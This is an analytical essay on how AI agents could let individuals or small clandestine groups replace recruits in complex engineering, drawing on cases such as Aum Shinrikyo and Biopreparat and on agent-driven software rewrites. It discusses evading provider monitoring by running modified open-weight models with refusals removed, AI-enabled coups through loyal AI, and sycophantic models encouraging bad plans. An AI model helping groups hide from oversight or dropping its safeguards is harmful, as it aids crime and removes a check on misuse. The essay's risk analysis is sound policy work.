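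An analyst told Public Radio Tulsa (2011) that such networks are fairly simple to build, often from equipment anyone can buy. The Zetas still needed technicians and engineers to design and maintain theirs, and appear to have kidnapped some of them. In two years, kidnappers took at least 13 mobile-phone network technicians in north-eastern Mexico, and none came back alive. The Mexican military began dismantling the Zetas' network in 2011.

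Hamas had a territory to dig from, plenty of labour, and diggers who had worked on smuggling tunnels under Gaza's border with Egypt. Palestinian militants used a tunnel to raid Israel in 2006, and by August 2014, according to a case study in Ackerman's special issue, the Israeli military claimed to have found and destroyed more than 30. START's *Intern team authors peer-reviewed journal article on Hamas* reports the researchers' conclusion that the tunnels had only limited success as an offensive tool, though they spread fear and proved that Hamas could complete complex engineering. That conclusion now looks too modest, since Morag (2025), in *Subterranean Warfare's Strategic Coming of Age*, argues that tunnels became strategically important to both sides in the war that began in October 2023, by which time Hamas kept virtually all its strategic assets underground.

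Khan's network sold technology and know-how from Pakistan's state nuclear programme to other governments until its exposure in 2004. It shows how expertise leaks out of a state, but offers little evidence of what a group can develop without one.

According to START, groups are most likely to try complex engineering when their situation changes, their existing technology can't cope, and they can't get what they need from outside. These conditions were arguably a key reason the IRA, FARC and the Zetas tried it, so building was a second choice. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) calls violent groups "early adopters", and adopting an existing product is usually much less trouble than developing one. If agents make building cheaper, some groups may choose to build what they would previously have bought or gone without.

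The IRA, FARC, the Zetas and Hamas also benefited from projects that were useful before they were finished. FARC didn't need a submarine to profit from a slightly better boat, and the Zetas could use the first stretch of their network before they built the next. These groups also found out quickly whether each version worked. A group that gets nothing until the whole system is complete has to pay for years of development without return, and it may not discover its mistakes until the end.

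### Five features that may go with success

Ackerman's project linked five features to success: an appetite for risk, sustained resources, a specialised unit in a fairly secure place, perseverance and available expertise. These are hypotheses. Five features that a group either has or lacks can combine in 32 ways, so six cases are too few to show which features matter and which merely accompany the others. Money, for instance, helps a group obtain both expertise and a place to work.

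The choice of cases is also a problem. For the Hamas study, at least, START says that a team of interns drew up a long list of groups and cases, then narrowed it according to how much literature was available and how interesting the cases were. Projects that fail early rarely produce much literature, so this method is likely to miss them. Suppose that 80% of groups that attempt complex engineering like taking risks, and that this makes no difference to whether they succeed. If researchers pick five successful groups, there is a 74% chance that at least four will be risk-takers. The researchers might reasonably, but wrongly, suspect that taking risks helps.

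It is also hard to tell whether perseverance helps, because any group that succeeds after twenty years must have persevered for that long. We would need to know how many groups also persevered but failed, as Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme did.

### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* estimates that it had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. It controlled about two dozen properties, had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Aum therefore seemed to have most of Ackerman's five features.

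Asahara had predicted an apocalypse since 1985. In 1990 his cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. The defeat seems to have turned it from preparing to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. The cult tried to make biological weapons that year and again from 1992. It released large quantities of the resulting material in and around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. Several members accidentally exposed themselves and were also unharmed.

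The cult's chemical programme killed and injured people on several occasions. In March 1995, members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) quotes a toll of 13 dead and 6,252 injured. Police arrested Asahara and other leaders soon after the attack, and Japan executed him and twelve followers in 2018.

Much of what is known about the inner workings of the programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, including some on death row. The team concluded that the biological programme failed, but that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested.

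### Why Aum's biological programme failed

Danzig attributed the difference to practical skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas someone with appropriate training in chemistry can follow a recipe. Bleek also thinks biology depends more on tacit knowledge. He points out that the head of the biological programme had studied viruses, wasn't a microbiologist and lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. Asahara, who had no scientific training, may have thought a virologist was the right person for the job.

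Danzig's team also blames the way the cult was run. Because Aum was a strict hierarchy, its leaders could start and fund a programme without convincing anybody. But this gave money and power to people who were badly placed to judge the work, and who persuaded, isolated or killed those who disagreed with them. Bleek describes short attention spans and little interest in technical difficulties. In one case, the cult used a product even though animal tests had shown that it had no effect. Cheap tests and repeated tries are very valuable to a group that pays attention to the results, but Aum's leaders often ignored them.

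Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) put more weight on the cult's ideas. They attribute its difficulties to unchecked fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Bleek's account has plenty of examples of the fantastical thinking. Members were fascinated by the idea of mirrors several miles wide that would float in space and reflect the sun's rays. Some visited Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia to read about machines for causing earthquakes, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium for nuclear weapons. But Nehorayoff and colleagues wrote about the nuclear and chemical programmes, so their explanation doesn't directly compete with Danzig's account of what went wrong in biology.

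Fear of the police also set back Aum's weapons work. In autumn 1990 police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and it didn't resume work on biological weapons until 1992. It later rushed the subway attack because it again expected a raid. Danzig's team calls the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", yet finds that even occasional or expected police action badly disrupted the work. Secrecy also limited the skills the cult could draw on, because the leaders did most of the key work themselves.

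These explanations are compatible, but they explain different things. The chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, the same funds and the same fear of the police, but only the chemical programme killed anyone. The shared problems can't account for that difference on their own, so something particular to the biological work must have mattered, and missing practical skill is the obvious candidate. The comparison isn't clean, because different people ran the two programmes and the chemists may have been better at their jobs. The shared problems can explain why both programmes achieved less than their budgets would suggest. With a more sensible leader, the chemical programme might have killed many more people.

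Bleek believes that several things went wrong in the cult's biological programme, and that any one of them would probably have been enough to make it fail. In a chain of steps like this, fixing one weak step barely changes the odds, so an excellent adviser on a single step wouldn't have rescued the programme, but an adviser who was good at all of them might have.

Aum's failure is more reassuring if it came from the difficulty of biology than if it came from Aum's own shortcomings. Bleek gives the two roughly equal weight and warns that later groups may be less inept. He worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, so his agreement with it isn't fully independent. Danzig's team also stresses that gaps and uncertainties remain even in hindsight.

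Danzig's team suggests treating a failed attempt as a warning that the group may later succeed, because Aum persisted through accidents and its successes came after or alongside significant failures. That fits the chemical programme well. The cult was just as persistent in biology but had no success, probably because its members couldn't work out what they were doing wrong. Perseverance seems to help mainly when a group can learn from its failures, which AI agents could help it do.

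### Which of the five features an AI agent could supply

Expertise is the feature that agents affect most. If its safeguards didn't stop it, an agent could provide some of the expertise that the smugglers got from Russian engineers and the Zetas got from kidnapped technicians, without the group having to hire or abduct anyone. An agent might also have taught Aum's virologist much of what a bacteriologist knows and helped him work out why his attempts were failing, but it couldn't have given him the manual skill that comes from practice.

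Agents can also do some of the labour, such as calculation, design and programming, but people still have to dig tunnels and build boats, and somebody has to pay for them. CIMSEC reports that a narco-submarine can cost more than $10 million. If design and expert advice made up a fifth of the cost of a $10 million vessel, a group that got both free would still need $8 million. Agents therefore reduce the need for sustained resources, but they reduce it less when more of the project is physical.

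Agents might make perseverance easier. An agent can repeat a tedious task for as long as someone keeps it running, so a group could survive more setbacks before its members lost patience, though the members would still decide whether to carry on. Agents could also improve planning, which Aum needed more than stamina. A competent agent would have flagged the earthquake machine as hopeless and a product that failed its tests as not worth using. Asahara probably wouldn't have listened, given how the cult treated dissenters, and a sycophantic model might even have encouraged him.

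Agents can't supply the willingness to take risks, although people may need less of it if they believe that working with an agent is safer than recruiting accomplices. Agents also can't provide a place to build things, as the jungle did for FARC and its territory did for Hamas. A weapons plant relies heavily on such a place, but one person can write software in a rented flat. We should therefore expect agents to help clandestine groups with software well before they help as much with anything that needs a workshop or a laboratory.

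Sound leadership isn't on Ackerman's list, but Aum's history is a good argument for adding it. Someone who works alone with agents doesn't have to obey a leader like Asahara, and so may do better work. But that person's own judgement matters more, because no colleagues will question a bad plan and an agent's objections are easy to ignore. Aum's scientists also relied on the cult for money, buildings and workers. Agents could replace some of the workers, but a scientist working alone would still have to find the money and the buildings.

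## Secrecy, trust and the number of people who must take part

Someone who works alone has no colleagues who could help with the project or reveal it. A secret group risks exposure with every new member. Each must be willing to take part, competent enough to be useful, and silent for as long as the project lasts. A lawful company can recruit openly, and its main concern is whether applicants are competent.

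Recruiting is risky even when people say no. Suppose a group needs ten recruits, and one in five of the people it approaches agrees. It must approach about fifty people, and the forty who refuse will know something about the group. If each of them independently has a 2% chance of going to the police, there is a 55% chance that at least one does. The group can lower this risk by approaching only close friends and relatives, but then it is limited to the skills they have.

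### Control at the price of secrecy

Once people have joined, somebody has to manage them. In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander wrote a letter to an explosives expert to complain about the expert's expenses. The expert had received 75,000 rupees for his family's trip to Egypt, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the rest. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) uses the letter as an example of the frequent disagreements in such groups over money, tactics and even the cause.

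Accounts and reports help leaders catch this kind of thing, but they also help the police. In 1986 French police seized a large cache of documents from ETA, the Basque separatist group, which led to a series of damaging raids. The next year they caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure.

Jacob Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013) is about this trade-off between control and secrecy. Leaders can watch their members closely, which creates evidence, or leave less evidence and have less control over what members do.

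Shapiro and Siegel explain that leaders of covert groups often have to discipline bad members and keep them, where a lawful employer might sack them, because replacements are few and each new recruit is a security risk. To discipline members fairly, leaders need a record of each member's past performance, because luck affects covert operations so much that a single failure doesn't show whether someone was lazy or unlucky. When leaders are killed or captured, the group loses what they remember about its members. Passing this history on by word of mouth isn't much safer than writing it down, since interrogators can get it from a captured member.

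Shapiro and Siegel looked for these problems in ninety memoirs by people who had taken part in terrorist groups since 1880. Fifty-seven reported significant trouble with members whose aims differed from their leaders', and twenty-five mentioned monitoring that made the group less secure. The true share is probably higher, because memoirists tend to leave out dull details such as paperwork. But sixty-five of the memoirs describe at least three levels of authority, which five people living together wouldn't need. The trade-off should matter most to groups too big for everyone to see what everyone else is doing.

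### How the risk grows with numbers

Suppose each member independently has a probability q of exposing the project in any given year, whether by talking, defecting or making a mistake. The chance that none of N members does so is (1 − q)^N, so the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − q)^N

The table uses an invented q of 1%.

| Members | Risk in one year | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
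| 5 | 5% | 22% |
| 20 | 18% | 63% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

In this model, the risk depends on the total person-years spent on the project. Five people working for ten years run the same 39% risk as fifty people working for one. A group therefore gains no secrecy by using fewer people if the work takes proportionately longer. But if agents do enough of the work that five people can finish in one year what used to take fifty people a year, the risk falls from 39% to 5%.

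Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a very similar model to argue that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light. Grimes puts the chance of exposure within t years at

1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

where p does the same job as q. He estimated p from three real scandals: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. His lowest estimate is about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. At his highest estimate, which comes from the FBI case, the limit is 42 people. At the 1% in the table, it is one.

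Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only conspiracies that came to light. Nobody knows how many others stayed secret, so the estimates of p may be too high. The three cases also have little in common, and the people who exposed them worked for the institutions concerned and found out what others were doing, but weren't conspirators themselves. Many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim, so later exposure doesn't mean that they failed.

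Grimes's head counts, on the other hand, may make his estimates of p too low. He counted all 30,000 NSA staff and about 500 people in FBI forensics, though far fewer may have known what was wrong. He did this deliberately, to be generous to the conspirators. If only the 28 FBI hair analysts involved had known, his method would put p at about 0.4%, roughly a thousand times his lowest estimate.

In real groups, members' chances of exposing the project also aren't independent or equal. If each of fifty members has a 1% chance of exposing it in a year, the group's risk could be as low as 1%, if the same event would make them all talk, or as high as 50%, if no two would ever talk in the same year. Founders probably recruit the people they trust most first, so the tenth recruit may add more risk than the second. Replacing the last few recruits with agents would then cut the risk by more than those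 recruits' share of the membership.

None of this gives us a good value of q for a clandestine group. Its members may be more committed than civil servants, but police are also looking for them, and Grimes did not model discovery by outsiders. Fear of discovery can also set back a group's work, as it did when Aum Shinrikyo dismantled its own facilities. We can be fairly confident that adding people increases the risk, but not about the size of the increase.

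### Workers who don't know the purpose

Grimes assumed that a faked moon landing would have involved all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak. Hagen thinks perhaps only a few hundred people could have revealed the truth, because an organisation can employ many people and tell very few of them what their work is for.

The Soviet Union did something like this with biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes an organisation founded in 1973 that was outwardly a civilian drug and vaccine company, with some forty research and production facilities. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons the year before, and according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, this made the programme even more secret than the nuclear one. Access required a special clearance, and even Biopreparat's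 managers couldn't learn about high-level decisions. Zilinskas and a colleague asked former scientists how the military had planned to use the weapons, but none had held a high enough clearance to know.

The scientists they interviewed did know that the Soviet Union was developing weapons, so the secrecy relied partly on a false justification. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that their country had to do the same. Some found these briefings crude. The Guardian's obituary (2001) reported that Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, said he did not know for a long time that his work violated the treaty. He became the programme's first defector in 1989, about seventeen years after its expansion began.

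The compartments probably helped, since so large an organisation went seventeen years without a defector. But military scientists still let information slip to Biopreparat colleagues while working together or relaxing. Deceived workers may also feel little duty to protect a secret they never agreed to keep.

Compartments also make the work harder. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a covert programme's measures to avoid detection conflict with producing knowledge, which depends on people sharing what they have learned. Lynn Eden's introduction to a set of reviews of the book, in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, lists secrecy, rigid planning, shortages and political interference as pressures that led Soviet staff to focus on "correct" procedures and even to fake results. The Soviet programme still produced very large quantities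 of biological agents, but it had a superpower's budget and could afford the waste.

A small group can't easily copy this arrangement. It has no drug company to use as cover and no security service to brief its staff. It would also struggle to keep many of its few members ignorant, because integrating a complex system requires people who understand how the parts fit together.

### When agents replace recruits

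An agent doesn't have to believe in the group's cause. It won't boast to a friend, sell its story, lose its nerve after an argument or steal from the group's funds. Someone still has to check its work for mistakes, but doesn't have to watch for theft. Agents could therefore reduce the number of people who might leak information and also ease Shapiro's trade-off.

AI agents also reduce the number of people who could refuse to take part. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument about seizures of power. It starts from the premise that seizing and holding a country has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials. Those people can refuse, which has stopped some attempts and presumably discouraged others. The report argues that sufficiently capable AI could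 do their work, and that a few people could control such AI by making it loyal to them, openly or secretly, or by keeping the most powerful systems to themselves. If all this is right, a handful of people could take power without persuading anyone else to help.

Much of this reasoning applies to engineering too. If a project needs forty people, each of the forty can refuse to take part. If agents do the work of thirty-five of them, only five people can refuse. This matters even if refusals are rare, because a single refusal by the only person with a necessary skill can end a project.

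The premise about control fits small groups less well. Davidson and his co-authors are mainly concerned with people such as heads of state and the leaders of AI companies, who may be able to decide whom an AI obeys. A small group is usually a customer, and the agents it rents follow rules that someone else wrote. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Davidson proposes AI systems that follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Such an agent would be more likely than most human accomplices to refuse to help a group break the law, or to report a group with something to hide.

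### The provider as a witness

Many people use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. A hosted model may refuse to help, and the provider can see how customers use it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud to work on conventional weapons. Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. A group that replaces its recruits with hosted agents therefore exposes its work to outsiders it didn't choose and can't swear to secrecy.

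An AI provider may notice misuse only after it has done harm. Anthropic reports that lone operators sustained attacks on many victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier, so some did a good deal of harm before the company stopped them. We also can't tell from such reports how much misuse goes unnoticed, because a provider can describe only what it finds. Grimes's sample has the same weakness, since it includes only conspiracies that were exposed.

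Whether hosted agents make a project easier to hide depends heavily on that unknown detection rate. Suppose one person has the same invented 1% yearly chance of giving the project away, and the provider independently has a 20% chance of noticing and reporting it. The total risk is about 21%, the same as for a group of 23 people without agents. If the provider's chance is only 2%, the total risk is about 3%, the same as for a group of three. Someone who could do the job with ten trusted friends instead would be safer with the friends at the 20% rate, but much safer with the agents at the 2% rate.

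Agents also leave records of their work, including instructions, drafts and logs, whereas two people who plan something on a walk leave only their memories of it. These records could be more useful to an investigator than ETA's papers, because they may cover almost every step and the provider may hold a copy. But they help most once somebody has a reason to look at them, so they may do more to convict people than to stop them.

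### Models on private hardware

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that people can run the models on their own computers, where no provider can witness what they do. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that developers can't then monitor use, update the safeguards or recall the model. Users can also modify the model, so they may be able to stop it refusing requests. Most of the argument that providers act as a check on small groups therefore doesn't apply to projects that such a model can handle.

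The number of projects a group can complete with models on its own hardware depends on how far these models lag behind the best hosted ones. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the lag is six months to a year. A group that needs the best model available today may have to let a provider see its work, but if it can wait a year, a model on its own hardware might be good enough. Monitoring by providers therefore delays the loss of this check at each new level of ability. The delay has some value because it gives providers time to learn what misuse looks like and warn others before the same abilities are available without supervision.

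Running agents on private hardware removes only the provider as a possible witness. The remaining members can still talk, and the computer still holds records that investigators might find. A group that writes software may have no other witnesses, but one that builds something physical also has to deal with sellers, landlords and neighbours, any of whom might become suspicious.

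## What one or a few engineers can now build with AI agents

Lawful software projects are the best evidence of how agents affect the labour bottleneck, because their engineers can hire openly, ask anyone for advice and publish what they learn, and they need hardly any materials. If one person with agents couldn't do a team's work in those conditions, a group in hiding would be very unlikely to manage it.

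In 2026 several companies reported that one or a few engineers had done work that would once have taken a team a year or more. Some of these companies sell AI agents, and companies prefer to write about projects that went well. Their reports are good evidence that such projects can succeed, but the results may not be typical.

### How a person directs the agents

A large job usually starts with a specification, a description of what the finished program must do. Agents split the job into tasks small enough to finish and check separately. For each task, an agent writes code and revises it until it passes its tests, which are short programs that check whether the code gives the right results. Meanwhile, the person reads samples of the work, looks for recurring mistakes, and changes the instructions.

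Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been making Bun crash.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Anthropic's model Claude how to translate the patterns in Bun's code, and Claude wrote the answers up as a guide. He then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. Within about two minutes of his starting on the rest, agents sharing one copy of the code were repeatedly undoing each other's changes. He banned the commands responsible and split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy.

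One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons why it wouldn't work. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, which made them less likely to accept its mistakes. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the writing took about two days, and at that point none of the code worked. Agents spent about another 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 compiler errors, then worked through the failing tests until every test passed on the six combinations of operating system and processor that Sumner was testing. When something went wrong, he preferred to change the agents' instructions rather than correct the code by hand, because the same mistake was probably in other files too.

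Other engineers direct their agents more closely. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, quotes an engineer who translated part of the Ladybird web browser early in the year. The engineer decided what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. This produced about 25,000 lines of code in two weeks, while Sumner's agents averaged 49,000 lines a day. Better models probably explain some of that difference, and how much each engineer delegated explains some of the rest.

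Agents can also do part of the supervising. In a demonstration by OpenAI, one agent acted as a "watchdog" that kept the work consistent with the requirements. The human engineers remained accountable for every line of code they released.

### Two large rewrites

One engineer supervised the translation of Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig code, which took 11 days. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, 11 days of one engineer's time replaced three engineer-years of work, roughly a hundredfold saving in human labour.

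The true saving is smaller, because the 11 days cover only the work up to when Sumner adopted the new code. By July, his team had also completed 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 regressions (faults in things that used to work). The estimate of a year is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. But if the old way would have taken half as long as he thinks, and the later work added six weeks of one engineer's time, the saving would still be about tenfold.

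GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting company, rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, said it took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of his own time, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, adds that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

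Unlike Sumner, who had replaced everything at once, Toub replaced one component at a time. Colleagues kept improving the same program during the work, and GitHub shipped 135 releases. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for review), averaging more than 6,000 lines each.

GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections through which other software uses the program. Nobody has published how long that took them. If they spent ten weeks of work on it, the project took 13 weeks of human work rather than three, which would still be a small fraction of the work a team does in a year.

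Jovanović also points out that no human read all the new code. Nobody could have read it in the three working weeks Toub reports, because that would have meant reading more than 6,600 lines an hour for all of the roughly 120 hours. One engineer can replace a team on a job like this only if something other than human reading shows that the code works.

Both projects also used money in place of labour. Sumner's agents used about $165,000 of AI at list prices, or $15,000 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers use as much as $23,000 of AI a day. Three experienced engineers would probably cost more than $165,000 for a year, but a group without an employer to pay for the AI would have to raise the money itself. To avoid hosted models, a group would need enough computers to run dozens of agents at once, or would have to accept that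 the job would take longer.

### Why these jobs suited agents

Both teams had a working program to copy. Engineer's Codex observes that an existing program serves as a specification because it already defines how the new one should behave, so nobody has to think of every case in advance and write it down. But agents tend to miss the less obvious parts of the old program's behaviour. Bun's old code could keep track of about 8.4 million file names. During the translation, an agent put in a temporary number and never replaced it, which lowered the limit to 270,272, and some real projects hit it.

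Bun also had an unusually good set of tests. On one system, more than 60,000 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. The tests were written in a different language from Bun, so they worked on the new version without changes. Agents could therefore quickly check whether each repair had worked, and keep trying without taking up Sumner's time.

*Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) calls the Bun port a cautionary tale about what passing tests proves. It cites a count of 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer takes over some of the checking that Rust would normally do. The complaint is fair, since Sumner moved to Rust largely for that checking, but it is less serious than the count suggests. About 4% of the code is in such blocks, and most of them are a single line, typically a link to code in another language. The 19 regressions are more direct evidence of the limits of testing, since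 the tests caught none of them.

A mathematical proof can rule out faults that tests miss because it can cover every possible input up to some size, not just the particular inputs a test tries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing faults it found in them. A computer can check every step of these proofs, so nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning. Such work has historically taken experts years, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

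That comparison slightly overstates what the agents achieved. The seL4 proof covers what the whole kernel is supposed to do, whereas a typical result from Anthropic's project is that certain programs can't crash with a memory error. A program that can't crash this way can still do the wrong thing, so a person has to decide which properties are worth proving.

The supervisors were experts too. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself, partly by translating another program by hand, and that translation experience led him to replace everything at once in the rewrite. Toub holds one of Microsoft's most senior engineering ranks. Willison describes the Bun rewrite as "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and it is hard to imagine a novice designing it. These cases show how much agents multiply an expert's output, but they are weak evidence about what agents do for someone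 who doesn't know what good code looks like.

Sumner's agents also didn't have to write the hardest part of Bun, its JavaScript engine. Bun uses the engine from Apple's Safari browser, and the port left it unchanged. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust*, which describes using Claude to translate the core of another programming language, notes that Bun's port avoided the most interesting part of the problem this way. Anyone can build on free, well-tested components, which helps small groups, but it also means that the size of a finished product can exaggerate how much its builders had to solve.

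### Building something new

A group building a new system has no old program to copy and no ready-made tests. Engineer's Codex considers this harder than copying an existing one because nobody can check the result automatically until somebody has decided what it should be, and people often work that out by trying things. Agents can write the tests as well as the program, but if they misunderstand what the person wants, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding, and the program will pass them.

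OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes how three engineers built a project from nothing by directing the company's coding agent, Codex. After five months, they had about a million lines of code and some 1,500 merged pull requests. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, many while the engineers slept. Much of the engineers' job was arranging information so that agents could find it. One long instruction file worked badly, and they had more success with what they call a map.

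The Bun port also added about a million lines, and it took Sumner 11 days. OpenAI's engineers spent around 450 days between them, counting weekends, or about forty times as long. The comparison is rough, because lines of code are a crude measure and Sumner had a newer model, but the gap fits the idea that deciding what to build takes up much of the human time once agents write the code.

In old programs that many people depend on, the limit is instead how much of the agents' work engineers are prepared to accept. Microsoft reviewed ten months of agents' work on the core of .NET, which a great deal of business software runs on. Agents opened 878 pull requests and the team merged 535 of them, or 61%, which added about 95,000 lines. Agents could easily have written more, but the team kept its usual standards and full responsibility for what it shipped.

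### Broader measures

We can't tell from success stories how often agents fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents inside the company finish research tasks without human help. In October they finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates varied even more with the type of work than with its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of AI models, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

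Who checks the work explains much of the apparent conflict between a 46% success rate and a tenfold or hundredfold saving. Suppose an engineer has ten tasks that would take three hours each by hand, or 30 hours in total. Agents attempt all ten, and the engineer spends half an hour checking each result, then does the failed tasks by hand. With a 46% success rate, this takes about 21 hours, so the engineer is only 1.4 times as fast.

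If automatic tests do the checking instead, failed attempts take none of the engineer's time, so agents can try each task several times. With five independent tries, they would fail at only about 5% of the tasks. The engineer would have less than an hour and a half of work left and be about twenty times as fast with the same agents. The gain would be lower in practice because real attempts aren't independent. But a small group may still gain more from a good set of tests than from a somewhat better model.

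Two other benchmarks come closer to how a human customer would judge the work. FrontierCode 2.0 grades agents' changes to software by whether the project's maintainers would accept them. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance jobs and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index when researchers introduced it in October 2025.

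That is very fast progress, and it covers many kinds of work besides programming. But with a 41% success rate, a customer who handed a whole job to the agent without checking the result would be disappointed more often than not. An expert who can tell good results from bad ones gets much more out of such an agent than a novice who can't.

Controlled trials once gave less encouraging results. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites that result alongside an earlier experiment in which AI gave a 55.8% speed-up. The developers in METR's trial were working on mature programs, while those in the earlier experiment had a single well-defined task. .NET and Bun differ in the same way.

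METR's result is out of date because the study used the tools of early 2025, before agents could work alone for hours. A follow-up that METR described in early 2026 suggested a speed-up, but METR didn't trust the estimate because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld from the study the tasks they expected it to help with most. Such trials also measure how quickly people finish tasks they would have done anyway, so they miss projects like Bun's, which Sumner says his team would never have attempted by hand.

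### The work that people still do

Agents now do much of the work that used to take up a software team's time, such as writing code, translating it, running tests and tracking down errors, while people do more of the planning. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning was only a small part of what OpenAI's agents did. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. An earlier OpenAI report, from September 2026, says that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

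Some of this may be habit or caution, and agents could take on more of it as they improve. Choosing the goal is different, because it depends on what the person wants. An agent could have argued for either a faithful copy of Bun or a better design, but Sumner had to decide which he wanted. He chose the copy, partly so that his colleagues would recognise the code and could maintain it.

People also have to judge when the work is good enough. When every test passed, Sumner was confident enough to adopt the new code but not to release it officially. He had checked that the tests were really running, compared a good deal of the old and new code side by side, and tried the program himself. Agents did most of the reviewing, but he had to decide how far to trust them.

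Much of the remaining evidence came from users. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month, and anyone could try the new version before its official release. Prisma, a company that had run into failures with Bun, tested the new version against them. Anthropic put the new version into its own coding tool in June, and hardly anyone noticed the change. A lawful two-person company can get some of this help by publishing an early version and asking users to report problems, but a group that has to hide its product will discover many of its mistakes only when it uses the product for real.

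Labour is no longer much of an obstacle for a small group building software that an expert can specify and a computer can test. The group still needs the expert, and finding one is difficult, though much easier than finding a whole team. Someone who already has the expertise may not need to recruit anyone.

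## Reported misuse by individuals and small teams

People who use agents to commit crimes rarely publish their results, so most of what we know about their projects comes from the security companies and AI providers that caught them. These companies have reported several cases in which very few people did work that investigators would once have expected from a large organisation.

### VoidLink

VoidLink is malware for Linux. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the security company's researchers first thought it was the work of an advanced group because it was mature and well designed. The developer had accidentally left plans and source code exposed, and the plans seemed to confirm this view because they described three teams and more than 30 weeks of work, with schedules and coding rules.

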